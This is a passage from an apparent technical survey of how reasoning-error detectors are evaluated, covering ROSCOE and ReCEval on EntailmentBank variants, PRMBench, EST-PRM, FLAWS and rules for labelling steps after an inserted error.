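The support score detects hallucinations best but almost entirely misses negation. This is probably because "the Moon does not orbit Earth" resembles the correct conclusion, so the language model gives both a similar probability. The score seems to measure whether a conclusion fits the subject of its premises rather than whether it follows from them. The contradiction score is unstable. Its D for hallucinations was 0.45 on the test chains but 0.14 on the validation chains, a gap that the paper doesn't explain.

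The entailment score is the best single choice. It is higher than every ROSCOE group on all three errors, and it doesn't use a model fine-tuned on EntailmentBank. ReCEval therefore still leads on EB-challenge if a researcher has to pick one score in advance, although its lead on negation shrinks to 0.04.

The EB-regular results in the table may also contain a mistake. In the original ROSCOE results, the fine-tuned similarity group had a D of 0.85 for hallucinations, 0.96 for negation and 0.67 for swaps, while the alignment group had 0.52, 0.60 and 0.05. ReCEval reports nearly the same numbers with the group names reversed, so the two rows may be mislabeled. If they are mislabeled only for EB-regular, the similarity group fell from 0.85 to 0.34 on hallucinations, and the alignment group rose from 0.51 to 0.62. If they are mislabeled for both sets, the declines are as printed but belong to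 the other group. In either case, the better of the two groups fell from 0.85 to 0.62 on hallucinations, from 0.92 to 0.40 on negation and from 0.61 to 0.22 on swaps.

### Results for useless steps

Prasad and colleagues use information gain to detect useless steps. Only repetition occurs in both sets.

| Detector | Repetition, EB-regular | Repetition, EB-challenge | Paraphrase, EB-challenge | Irrelevant content, EB-challenge |
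|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| ROSCOE alignment (SA) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| ROSCOE similarity (SS) | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| ReCEval informativeness | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

ROSCOE's repetition scores suit exact copies, and it detects them better than ReCEval does (0.83 against 0.66 on EB-challenge). ReCEval relies on information gain, which is noisy. In the validation set, 73% of clean chains had a positive gain at every step, but so did 36% of chains with a repeated step. A detector that used only this yes/no test would have a D of about 0.36, so most of ReCEval's success must come from the size of the gain.

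The results for repetition errors also complicate the idea that EB-challenge is harder for detectors that compare texts. ROSCOE's alignment result hardly changes between the sets, while ReCEval's drops from 0.79 to 0.66.

ReCEval leads on irrelevant content by 0.67 to 0.54. Its lead on paraphrases, 0.68 to 0.64, is too small to mean much, because a D of 0.64 would have a standard error of about 0.05 even if the researchers used all 340 EntailmentBank test problems, half clean and half faulty.

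### What else changed between the sets

Prasad and colleagues attribute ROSCOE's lower results on EB-challenge to the removal of the overlap shortcut. The comparison can't support this for swaps, because the two sets use that name for different errors. Even ReCEval's drop from 0.64 to 0.39 may be due to the new kind of error rather than its location. Part of ReCEval's difficulty with swaps also comes from the program that splits steps into claims. With correct splits taken from the proof trees, the entailment score's D for swaps in the validation chains rose from 0.37 to 0.54.

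For hallucinations, both the location of the error and the source of the inserted text changed. ROUGE-1's result fell from 0.41 to 0.01, and since it was not trained on either kind of error, the decline must come from the change in the chains. This is good evidence that word overlap exposed many hallucinations in EB-regular. But the new distractors share more words with the problem than text from another problem does, so they would probably have lowered ROUGE-1's result even if they had replaced given facts.

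Negation offers the closest comparison, since both sets simply negate a statement. The results differ by type of detector. ROSCOE's contradiction scores fell only from 0.91 to 0.82. ROUGE-1 was already near 0 on EB-regular, because one added "not" barely changes the number of shared words. The large decline, from 0.92 to 0.40, occurred in embeddings trained on EB-regular's rule-based errors. This decline could equally be because the conclusions had less overlap to lose or because the new errors looked less like those in the training data.

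Testing ordinary embeddings on EB-challenge could help decide between these explanations, but Prasad and colleagues tested only the fine-tuned version there. The best D for ordinary embeddings on negation in EB-regular was 0.52. If they also reached about 0.5 on EB-challenge, location would explain little of the decline and fine-tuning would explain the rest.

The comparison also favours ReCEval because of how the two methods were trained. ReCEval's support and information scores rely on a language model fine-tuned on clean EntailmentBank chains, which remains useful on both sets. ROSCOE's embeddings were trained to recognise particular edits, and EB-challenge replaces some of those edits with new ones. The same researchers designed both the harder set and the method that scored best on it. This doesn't invalidate the result, but their choices of error and inserted text could unintentionally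 favour ReCEval, so an independent set would be more convincing.

### A crossed design

To separate location from the source of the text, a researcher could make every combination of the two. For a hallucination in the galaxy chain, this gives four versions:

| | Text from another problem | Distractor from the same problem |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the given fact | "Comets' orbits are elliptical, so shape can be used to classify objects" | "Classification is a kind of process, so shape can be used to classify objects" |
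| Replaces the conclusion | "Shape is a property of appearance, so comets' orbits are elliptical" | "Shape is a property of appearance, so classification is a kind of process" |

The two published versions are the top left and the bottom right. Let G and C stand for an altered given fact or conclusion, and let O and S stand for text from another problem or the same one. The two effects on Somers' D are then

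location effect = [(D(C,O) − D(G,O)) + (D(C,S) − D(G,S))] / 2

text effect = [(D(G,S) − D(G,O)) + (D(C,S) − D(C,O))] / 2

Their sum is D(C,S) − D(G,O), which is only roughly the difference between EB-challenge and EB-regular because EB-regular also alters some conclusions. For ROSCOE's alignment group, the difference is 0.62 − 0.85 = −0.23. If the missing results were 0.85 for a distractor in place of a given fact and 0.62 for foreign text in place of a conclusion, location would account for the whole decline. The source of the text would account for all of it if those two values were swapped.

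A researcher should also vary the detector's training, for example by fine-tuning one copy of the embeddings on altered given facts and another on altered conclusions, leaving a third without fine-tuning, and testing all three on both kinds of error. If the copy trained on conclusions detected altered conclusions about as well as the copy trained on given facts detected altered given facts, the decline in the published results would mainly reflect unfamiliar edits. If it still did much worse, the error's location would be the more likely cause. For negation, this comparison is enough because there is no foreign text to vary.

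All versions should come from the same clean chains, and the altered given fact and conclusion should belong to the same step. Otherwise, a difference in detection between the two kinds of error could be due to their position in the chain, since conclusions tend to come later than the facts that support them. The researcher should also replace text rather than add it in every version, so that length stays roughly constant.

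Even in this design, an edit to a given fact would leave a true conclusion that a reader can still derive from the problem text, while an edit to the conclusion would leave sound premises but a failed inference. A detector that accepts a step whenever its conclusion follows from the problem would miss the edited fact and catch the edited conclusion, which would be the right behaviour for some uses. The results for given facts and conclusions should therefore appear separately, not just as an average.

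### Later tests of the same detectors

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run newer detectors on EB-regular or EB-challenge. The closest test is by Prasad and colleagues, who replaced ReCEval's models with prompts to GPT-3.5-turbo on 50 validation chains. The GPT-3.5-turbo version had a D of 0.86 for hallucinations, 0.91 for negation and 0.38 for swaps, similar to the original results. The sample and the model are too limited to show how well a current language-model judge would perform.

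Tests on other data give reason to doubt that entailment models judge inferences well. In their survey, Lee and Hockenmaier discuss REVEAL, a collection of commonsense reasoning chains labeled separately for whether each step agrees with its source and whether it follows from earlier steps. These labels roughly match the distinction between given facts and conclusions. An entailment-type classifier was accurate at checking steps against their sources, but it scored more than 10 percentage points below language-model judges at checking whether steps followed from earlier ones. Lee and Hockenmaier take this as evidence against the way both ROSCOE and ReCEval use such models.

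*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) used two ROSCOE scores and two ReCEval scores as baselines on several other sets. ReCEval's results ranged from 0.28 to 0.66 out of a maximum of 1, and many were close to 0.5. The paper groups the ROSCOE and ReCEval scores together because they compare claims in pairs, whereas some of its other baselines judge each claim against all earlier claims. A conclusion that depends on several earlier steps may be hard to assess from pairs alone.

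*Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty, 2026) compared detectors' scores with human judgments of EntailmentBank chains. D was −0.02 for ReCEval, −0.10 for ROSCOE's alignment group, 0.07 for a language-model judge and 0.17 for MarODE, the researchers' own method. The human judges rated overall quality, not whether a chain contained one known error, so these results don't contradict ReCEval's high results on EB-challenge. Still, it is risky to assume that a detector with a D of 0.89 on inserted hallucinations can assess EntailmentBank reasoning in general. MarODE also came first in the paper's main test, but that lead has the same weakness as ReCEval's, because the researchers designed both the detector and the altered chains.

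## Errors written by a language model

A fixed rule can add "not" to a sentence or copy a step, but it can't misapply a theorem. To insert that kind of error, researchers give a language model a correct reasoning chain and instruct it to add the error. The model can imitate the original's wording and length, which should leave fewer signs of editing than a rule does, and it can adjust the later steps to fit the error.

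*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su et al., 2025) includes an example that would be very hard to produce with a text rule. The mean value theorem states that somewhere between any two points on a smooth graph, the slope equals the average slope between them. The theorem doesn't extend to curves in space, because each of the three coordinates may need a different point. The original chain takes this into account and refutes the claim in the problem with a counterexample. The altered chain applies the theorem anyway and arrives at a tidy proof of the false claim. Detecting the error requires knowing when the theorem holds.

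### How PRMBench inserts errors

PRMBench contains 6,216 maths problems with step-by-step solutions and 83,456 labels for individual steps. The error-free solutions come mainly from PRM800K, a dataset of maths solutions in which people labelled each step. Song and colleagues kept only fully correct solutions and removed low-quality ones.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then received the problem, its answer and the correct chain, along with a definition of one class of error and worked examples. It could change steps, add steps or change the question itself, as long as the result looked plausible but was flawed. It returned the altered chain in a fixed format with an explanation and a list of the steps that were now wrong. The same model therefore wrote the errors and labelled the steps.

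There are eight classes of error:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Redundancy | A chain that converts lire to dollars calculates 1.50/1200 = 0.00125, then calculates it again |
| Circular logic | To find x³ − 2x + 1, the chain assumes that the result is 2, substitutes it back and declares it verified |
| Counterfactual | The chain adds a 10% transaction fee that isn't in the problem and gets $1,375 instead of $1,250 |
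| Contradiction between steps | The chain uses x² = x + 1, then substitutes x² = x − 1 |
| Wrong domain | The chain replaces x³ with the cube root of x |
| Overconfident error | After correctly reaching $1,250, the chain adds that "after a closer look" the result is $12,500 |
| Missing condition | The chain squares away a square root of x − 3 and accepts x = −2, for which that root isn't a real number |
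| Misleading step | The chain applies the mean value theorem to a curve in space |

A ninth class consists of 165 alternative correct solutions written by the reasoning model QwQ. It tests whether a detector accepts an unfamiliar method.

A program discarded outputs that broke the format, and five volunteers checked 10% of the items. They judged whether someone might plausibly write the altered solution, whether it was wrong in the intended way, and whether it differed from the original. Over 92% of the checked items passed on correctness and over 98% on difference. If the unchecked items are similar, up to about 500 of the 6,216 items have an unsuitable error.

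Some error labels in one published item are doubtful. The solution needs a product of sines, but GPT-4o inserted a detour through the formula for a sum of sines. The labels mark steps 8 to 15 as wrong, yet the formula in step 9 is a true identity, and steps 10 and 11 apply it correctly. The first false calculation is in step 12. A detector therefore loses marks for accepting steps 9 to 11, which are true but contribute nothing to the solution.

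### The PRMBench score

Each detector labels every step as right or wrong, and the score combines two measures:

PRM-Score = w₁ · F1neg + w₂ · F1

F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of approved steps that are correct and R is the share of correct steps that the detector approves. F1neg is the same calculation for wrong steps. The published results are consistent with weighting F1 and F1neg equally, at 0.5 each. For example, GPT-4o has an F1 of 86.9 and an F1neg of 46.7, which average 66.8.

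The second measure matters because only about 16% of the steps are wrong. A detector that approves every step has an F1 of about 91 but an F1neg of 0, for a score of about 46. Flipping a coin for each step gives an F1 of about 63 and an F1neg of about 24, for a score of about 43. Song and colleagues list random guessing at 50 and conclude that some models do worse. By this calculation, all 25 models in their main comparison score higher than coin flipping, though the weakest, at 47.0, scores only slightly higher than approving every step.

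### Results by class

The table compares people with the best PRM and two general models. The human scores come from three volunteers and 50 items per class. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results are a better guide to which errors are hard than to what current models can do.

| Fault | People | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 80.2 | 50.4 | 57.0 | 68.5 |
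| Circular logic | 81.7 | 58.8 | 62.4 | 63.8 |
| Counterfactual | 84.8 | 73.7 | 72.0 | 72.9 |
| Contradiction between steps | 85.0 | 71.1 | 69.7 | 71.3 |
| Wrong domain | 81.3 | 72.2 | 70.7 | 71.0 |
| Overconfident error | 86.1 | 78.6 | 71.1 | 71.8 |
| Missing condition | 81.6 | 60.3 | 62.5 | 60.3 |
| Misleading step | 82.1 | 71.2 | 65.7 | 65.7 |
| No error | 96.2 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.8 |
| Overall | 83.8 | 68.2 | 66.8 | 68.8 |

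The Qwen PRM caught 50.6% of the counterfactual steps but only 5.4% of the redundant ones. This is partly because PRM datasets often label redundant steps as neutral rather than incorrect, so a PRM that approves them may be working as intended. ReasonEval-7B, which scores redundancy separately, did best among the PRMs on redundant steps, with 61.0. Missing conditions are difficult because each line can look like valid algebra while the chain leaves out a restriction. The Qwen PRM caught 24.1% of these errors.

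Most PRMs also accept too many wrong steps. Across all classes, the Qwen PRM accepted 93.8% of correct steps but caught only 38.7% of wrong ones. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% and caught 21.2%.

Writing out an analysis before the verdict helps a detector find errors. *R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to do this for each step and averaged its verdicts over ten analyses. The model scored 66.8 on PRMBench, against 58.3 for a PRM trained on the same human labels that outputs a score directly. The gains ranged from 3.6 points on redundancy to 10.4 on circular logic. Both detectors were trained on PRM800K, which also supplied PRMBench's clean chains, so their training data may have included the clean versions of some test chains.

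Published scores for the same detector can differ widely. The PRMBench paper's main table gives Skywork-PRM-7B a score of 65.1, but another of its tables gives 36.2, which is also the figure She et al. list. The detector approved 88.5% of correct steps in the higher-scoring result and 30.1% in the lower-scoring one, so a change of threshold is a likely cause.

A high PRMBench score doesn't guarantee that a process reward model (PRM) is useful for choosing answers. Song and colleagues had PRMs pick the best of eight solutions to each problem and compared the accuracy of their choices with their PRMBench scores. Somers' D between the two was −0.05 for seven PRMs on two sets of problems. In the fuller results, with 13 PRMs and four sets, it was 0.28, a weak positive association.

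### Wrong steps with a consistent continuation

In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) used model-written errors to study whether harmless changes disturb a detector. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct write five solutions to each of 1,000 maths problems. For half of the solutions, they told the same model to introduce an arithmetic mistake, a sign flip or a subtle logical error into one step near the middle. The later steps had to follow from the altered step and lead to a wrong answer, and the style, formatting and tone had to stay the same.

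After filtering, 4,687 chains remained. The researchers reviewed 200 of the altered chains and found that 98% had kept the original style. A program labelled each chain by comparing its final answer with the correct one. A detector that solves the problem itself can therefore reject a chain without finding the altered step, so the errors are easier to catch than they may seem. The earlier results for the judge V4-Flash show how much a wrong final answer can help a detector.

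Shihab and colleagues scored the chains with five PRMs and with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a judge. For each PRM, a chain's score is the average of its step scores, so one bad step in a long chain has little effect, unlike in ReCEval. The researchers measured how strongly the scores correlated with correctness, then repeated the measurement after three edits that should leave the label unchanged:

- inserting steps that restate what the chain has already established;
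- reordering steps that don't depend on each other;
- adding phrases such as "clearly" or "by definition".

The table gives the original Pearson correlation and how far it fell after each edit. A negative number means that it rose.

| Detector | Original correlation | Restatements | Reordering | Confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
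| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-8B | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3-8B judge | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

The correlations were modest even before the edits, and RLHFlow's was so low that it could not fall much further. Confident phrases had little effect on any detector.

Restatements can raise an average score by simple arithmetic. If a chain has k steps with an average score of r, and the m added steps have an average of s, then

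change in score = m/(k + m) · (s − r)

If a chain has eight steps with an average score of 0.5, adding two restatements that score 0.9 each raises the average to 0.58 without improving the reasoning. With the Qwen PRM, adding restatements raised the scores of 47.6% of chains by more than 10%.

Reordering had its largest effect on Math-Shepherd, whose correlation fell from 0.381 to 0.229. Shihab and colleagues attribute this drop to random noise in the scores. But their description of the score distributions suggests that the faulty chains' scores rose while the correct chains' scores stayed about the same. If so, reordering made errors harder to detect with Math-Shepherd.

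Some of the reordered chains may have been worse, in which case a detector would have been right to score them lower. Annotators checked a sample of 500 edited chains and found that 11.3% of the reorderings had broken the reasoning or changed the answer. The researchers removed the invalid chains that the annotators identified, but the annotators didn't see every edited chain.

### Errors in scientific papers

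The same method works on longer arguments. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into papers from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. They chose peer-reviewed papers to limit the number of genuine errors. The papers also had to have first appeared online after January 2025, so that the models were less likely to have seen them in training.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 edited passages in a paper's source text so that one of its key claims no longer held. They did not choose from a list of error types. Automatic filters then removed trivial edits, leaving 713 pairs of a paper and an error, 448 from Gemini and 265 from GPT 5.

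A detector reads the altered paper and returns a ranked list of suspect passages. It succeeds if one of the top k passages contains the error:

| Detector | Top 3 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

Even with ten attempts, the best detector missed about 61% of the errors. The measure doesn't directly penalize false alarms, so a human reviewer using GPT 5's list might have to read nine sound passages to find one bad one. These were leading models in late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

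### Traces left by the editing model

An editing model can leave signs that it wrote an error, most clearly in the wording, even though model-written errors have no fixed marker like an added "not". In PRMBench's example of a contradiction, the altered step begins "Incorrectly substitute". The chain about sines ends with "Therefore, the mistake didn't change the value of x", so a search for "mistake" would flag that chain without any mathematics. The labels treat this last sentence as correct, yet GPT-4o and Gemini both gave it the lowest possible score for validity, which suggests that such remarks can affect a detector's judgment.

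Inserted errors can also change the style in subtler ways. PRM800K solutions are often chatty, with remarks such as "Ok" and "Yes, that's correct", but in the example of circular logic the inserted steps are terse and formal. EST-PRM reduces this contrast because one model wrote both the solutions and the errors. Its human review of style is reassuring, but a trained classifier can detect patterns that people overlook. Neither Song and colleagues nor Shihab and colleagues tested this directly, for example by training a classifier on the steps without the problem. A researcher could also have the editing model reword the clean chains without adding errors, so that both versions have its style.

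A model also does not always preserve a chain's length when it inserts an error. Song and colleagues print eight faulty chains in full, and only two have as many steps as the original. The circular chain shrinks from 21 steps to 12, and the proof about curves from 14 to 7. EST-PRM's results for restatements show that extra steps alone can change a PRM's score, so detectors could plausibly use length as a shortcut here too. Neither paper measured how much length helps detectors find inserted errors.

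An error's position is another possible clue. PRMBench's overconfident errors first appear at step 11.4 on average, in chains of about 14 steps, while circular logic starts at step 4.9 in chains of about 10. Song and colleagues tested whether position affects accuracy, but not whether a detector could score well by guessing from position. PRMs such as Math-Shepherd caught later errors more often, while the general models' accuracy was stable. This may partly explain why PRMs do best on overconfident errors, especially since EST-PRM found that a confident tone has little effect.

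EST-PRM puts every inserted error near the middle of the chain. This would help a detector that had to identify the wrong step, but not one that only had to tell faulty chains from clean ones, since clean chains have middle steps too. PRMBench has a related weakness. About 97% of its chains contain an error, so a detector can assume that a chain is faulty and look for the most likely place.

The choice of fault may also depend on the editing model. GPT-4o inserted a 10% transaction fee as a plausible mistake, but other models might never make it. PRMBench's volunteers judged whether an altered solution could happen, not how often models produce one like it. Xi and colleagues added variety by using two editing models, but without a comparison with natural errors, it remains conjecture whether these faults are peculiar to the models that wrote them.

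Detectors from the same family as the editing model could have an advantage, because they may treat the same things as normal or recognise its phrasing. The overall rankings don't show an obvious advantage. GPT-4o ranked below o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Thinking on errors that GPT-4o had written. In EST-PRM, the two detectors based on Llama models had the lowest original correlations, although a Llama model wrote the errors. In FLAWS, Gemini ranked last, although it wrote most of the errors.

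But a weak detector can do better on its own errors than it would on errors from other sources. GPT-4o may be an example. On ProcessBench, where the errors are natural, She and colleagues list o1-mini at 87.9 and GPT-4o at 61.9. On PRMBench, o1-mini's lead shrinks from 26 points to 2. This is far from proof, because the two benchmarks use different formulas and kinds of error, and o1-mini was tested on only 394 of PRMBench's items. Neither Song and colleagues nor Shihab and colleagues tested for a family advantage.

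A proper test needs at least two editing models that also serve as detectors, as in FLAWS. Let a(d, e) be the share of errors by editor e that detector d finds. Then

own-error advantage = [a(GPT, GPT) − a(GPT, Gemini) + a(Gemini, Gemini) − a(Gemini, GPT)] / 2

Suppose GPT 5 found 45% of its own errors and 36% of Gemini's, while Gemini found 22% of its own and 17% of GPT 5's. The models' average advantage in finding their own errors would be (9 + 5)/2 = 7 percentage points. If GPT 5's errors were easier for both models to find, that effect would cancel out in the average. The comparison is fairest on papers that both models edited. Xi and colleagues started with 623 papers and ended with 713 pairs, so at least 90 papers have an error from each model.

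## The steps after the error, and whether the label is right

An inserted error can affect every later step, so the researcher has to choose how the chain continues and how to label those steps. The researcher also has to check that the altered step really is wrong.

### Two ways to continue

Suppose a shop has 6 boxes of 12 pencils, keeps 8 pencils for its staff and sells the rest in sets of 4 for $3 each. How much money do the sets bring in? A researcher changes the result of step 2 from 64 to 60 and can then continue in two ways:

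| Step | Clean chain | Later steps unchanged | Later steps recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 12 = 72 | 6 × 12 = 72 | 6 × 12 = 72 |
| 2 | 72 − 8 = 64 | 72 − 8 = **60** | 72 − 8 = **60** |
| 3 | 64 ÷ 4 = 16 | 64 ÷ 4 = 16 | 60 ÷ 4 = 15 |
| 4 | 16 × 3 = 48 | 16 × 3 = 48 | 15 × 3 = 45 |

If the later steps stay as they were, step 2 ends with 60 pencils and step 3 starts with 64. A program that only compares numbers between steps can find this mismatch without doing any subtraction. But it can't identify which step is wrong, and it might flag step 3, where the contradiction appears.

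In the recomputed chain, every step starts from the previous step's result. The only false calculation is 72 − 8 = 60, so a detector has to check the subtraction to find it. But recomputing also changes the final answer from $48 to $45, so a detector can reject the chain without checking the altered step, as it can with EST-PRM's chains. Asking the detector to identify the wrong step makes this shortcut harder to exploit.

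Models sometimes continue as if they had not made a mistake. *Empirical Investigation of Neural Symbolic Reasoning Strategies* (2023) describes short arithmetic chains in which a model wrote a wrong step, then wrote a correct step and reached the right answer. Leaving the later steps unchanged after injecting an error can therefore produce a realistic chain, although these examples don't show how often models continue this way.

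### Is a valid step with a wrong value wrong?

Steps 3 and 4 of the recomputed chain are correct calculations, since 60 ÷ 4 is 15 and 15 × 3 is 45. But the shop doesn't have 60 pencils to sell, so 15 is the wrong number of sets. Researchers have labelled such steps in several ways:

| Labelling rule | Labels for the recomputed chain |
|---|---|
| Judge each step on its own | right, wrong, right, right |
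| Judge the whole chain up to each step | right, wrong, wrong, wrong |
| Give carried errors their own class | right, wrong, carried, carried |
| Cut the chain after the first error | right, wrong |
| Record only the first error | step 2 |

*ProcessBench* (2024) records only the first error because it is debatable whether later steps count as correct. In its example, one step finds x = 2 instead of x = 3, and the next steps do valid algebra with the wrong x. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* avoids this ambiguity by discarding everything after the first error. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) puts valid steps that rely on an earlier error in a separate class, which keeps more information about the later steps.

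*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, uses a rule between the extremes. If a chain falsely claims that a dog barks in the recording, a later step that uses the bark to choose an answer counts as wrong, but a step that only restates the current position counts as right. By this rule, steps 3 and 4 of the pencil chain are wrong, but an added sentence such as "so there are 60 pencils to sell" could count as right even though it is false.

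Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, label prefixes, meaning the chain from its beginning up to a given step. They argue that later steps inherit an error, which leaves their individual correctness ill-defined, whereas it is always clear whether a prefix contains an error. If y(t) is 1 when any of the first t steps is wrong and 0 otherwise, then

y(t + 1) ≥ y(t)

because adding steps can't remove an error from the text. The labels for the recomputed chain are 0, 1, 1, 1. The first error is where the label changes from 0 to 1, so prefix labels and first-error labels contain the same information. Labels for individual steps can contain more. If step 4 also had a mistake of its own, they would change from 0, 1, 0, 0 to 0, 1, 0, 1, while the prefix labels would stay the same.

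Prefix labels fit poorly when a chain corrects itself. If the pencil chain said "wait, 72 − 8 is 64" and continued correctly, every later prefix would still count as wrong. Jia and colleagues leave self-correction out of their main analysis. *InT* (2026) looks for critical errors. An error is critical only if no later step corrects or disputes it, so the corrected chain would have none. A rule that records the earliest false claim would still mark step 2. Researchers should check which rule each test follows before comparing results.

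### How the labels affect the score

A detector can locate an error exactly and still score badly if it follows a different rule from the labels. Suppose it judges prefixes and marks steps 2, 3 and 4 of the recomputed chain as wrong. It gets only two of the four steps right against labels for individual steps. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to mark every step after the first error as wrong. PRMBench's usual score would have penalised those marks, so they instead measured how often the detector found the first error. *MPBench* (2025) scores finding the first error and finding all errors as separate tasks.

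Detectors usually do worse at finding the first error than at labelling individual steps. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers AI agents that use software tools, the strongest model was 81.6% accurate on steps and 65.8% accurate on first errors. Chi and Wang found a similar gap in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, testing five models on 100 chains of 7 to 10 steps. Gemini 3.1 scored 94.1% on steps and 82.5% on first errors, and GPT-5 scored 86.6% and 57.5%.

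Chi and Wang conclude that finding the first error takes more than ordinary step classification. The gap alone doesn't establish this. To find an error in step k, a detector must accept the k − 1 sound steps before it and reject the faulty one. If it judges each step correctly with probability a, independently of the others, then

first-error accuracy = aᵏ

For an error in step 4, this gives 0.941⁴ = 0.78 for Gemini and 0.866⁴ = 0.56 for GPT-5. Both models did slightly better than these figures, so ordinary mistakes on individual steps could explain the whole gap.

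### Recomputing a chain with a symbolic prover

Chi and Wang's method makes chains like the recomputed one above, but in formal logic rather than arithmetic. A program builds each clean chain backwards from a target conclusion, then inserts a fault suited to the rule used in the chosen step. For example, if the rule states that exactly one of two statements is true, the fault might allow both to be true. A symbolic prover, which applies logical rules mechanically, verifies the clean chain and rederives the later steps from the faulty step's false conclusion. A language model then translates both chains into English, using the same names and background story. Its instructions forbid words such as "mistake" and "invalid" that could give away the label.

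For most faults, the prover also tests whether the altered conclusion still follows from the original steps before it, and the program rejects the chain if it does. This test is stricter than checking that the text has changed. For example, the program would reject a chain in which a fault turned "72 − 8 = 64" into "72 − 8 = 8 × 8", because the new conclusion would still follow.

Some faults don't make a conclusion false, so Chi and Wang use a different test for them. They check for a rule applied in the wrong direction, a step that comes before something it depends on, or a circular argument. One published example is about a baker called Monkey Buns. The correct chain derives that he makes animal-shaped pastries, then uses this to derive that baking brings him joy. The faulty chain omits the pastry step and derives the joy directly. Its remaining steps and final conclusion are the same as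 the correct chain's.

This label is questionable. In the faulty chain, the facts and the rule that establish the pastries come before the skipped step, so the conclusion about joy still follows. The derivability test would have rejected this chain. It counts as faulty only if a sound chain must state every intermediate conclusion.

Chi and Wang also label every step from the fault onwards as wrong. This makes sense when later steps use a false value, but a skipped or repeated step may not introduce one. Their 20,000 training chains include 869 with a missing prerequisite and 1,185 with a redundant step, about 10% in total. Many of the later steps in these chains may be sound despite being labelled wrong.

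The method is mainly meant to produce training data, but much of it would also suit a test. The clean and faulty chains are identical up to a known step, the continuation is coherent, and for most faults the prover confirms that the altered conclusion doesn't follow. But a test should not simply adopt the training labels, which mark the faulty step and every later one as wrong. If the error is in step 2 of an eight-step chain, seven steps are labeled wrong, but if it is in step 7, only two are, so an average over steps would give early errors much more weight.

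### Step labels from a planner

Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, avoid carried errors by never building on a wrong step. They use planning puzzles, such as moving cars between ports on a ferry that holds one car. At each point, a program samples several random actions and grades them, then continues with the best possible action. Every graded action therefore follows a correct history. The examples below are invented, but they follow the rules of two of the puzzles:

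| Kind of action | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | Unload a car that isn't on the ferry |
| Dead end | 0.25 | Leave a room with its light on through its only door, which then breaks, when the task is to turn off all lights |
| Backtracking | 0.5 | Sail away empty and have to return for a waiting car |
| Valid but not optimal | 0.75 | Take a car to its port by way of another port |
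| Optimal | 1 | Load the waiting car |

The method produced 984,974 graded steps from 14,714 problems. The planner guarantees that its plans are optimal, so the scores don't depend on anyone's opinion of a step. But the scores combine two properties that other tests keep separate. Only an impossible action breaks the puzzle's rules, while scores from 0.25 to 0.75 measure how much a permitted action hinders progress. A test with yes/no labels would need a cutoff, and a high cutoff would label a harmless detour as an error. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains* tells annotators not to mark valid but longer methods as errors.

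The planner's data also can't show whether a detector flags an error once several coherent steps have followed it, because that test requires a continuation like Chi and Wang's.

### How a label can be false

An edit that should break the reasoning may leave it sound. A negated statement can stay true, as with "some moons are not icy", and readers can often fill in a missing step. Two less obvious cases could arise in the pencil problem:

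- **The altered step begins a second route to the answer.** An editing model might replace step 2 with "72 ÷ 4 = 18 sets", intending an error because this includes the staff's pencils. If the next step subtracts the staff's 2 sets, the result is 16 again.
- **An irrelevant sentence helps.** "Eight pencils make two sets" may look like padding, but it supports the second route.

Missing steps are especially hard to label because researchers disagree about how much a chain must spell out. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues can label a true step as wrong if it lacks a justification. They note that ProcessBench does so only when the gap affects the validity of the solution. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), which labels errors in model-written physics solutions, doesn't treat a plausible claim as false just because its proof is missing.

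Software testers have a similar problem in mutation testing, where they make small changes to a program and see whether its tests fail. Some changes, called equivalent mutants, have no effect on what the program does. For example, a loop that counts up from 0 by ones stops at the same point whether its condition is "less than 10" or "not equal to 10". No test of the program's behaviour can catch this change, so counting it as a miss would make the tests look worse than they are.

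For a detector of reasoning errors, the effect on Somers' D is easy to calculate. Let q be the share of supposedly faulty chains that are actually sound. Then

D = (1 − q) · D(faulty) + q · D(sound)

where D(faulty) compares clean chains with the truly faulty ones, and D(sound) compares clean chains with those that are altered but sound. A perfect detector of errors would have a D(faulty) of 1 and a D(sound) of about 0. If 10% of the labels were false, its overall D would be 0.9. A detector that merely recognised signs of editing could score 1, so false labels can put a shortcut ahead of a real check of the reasoning.

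### Checks by solvers and people

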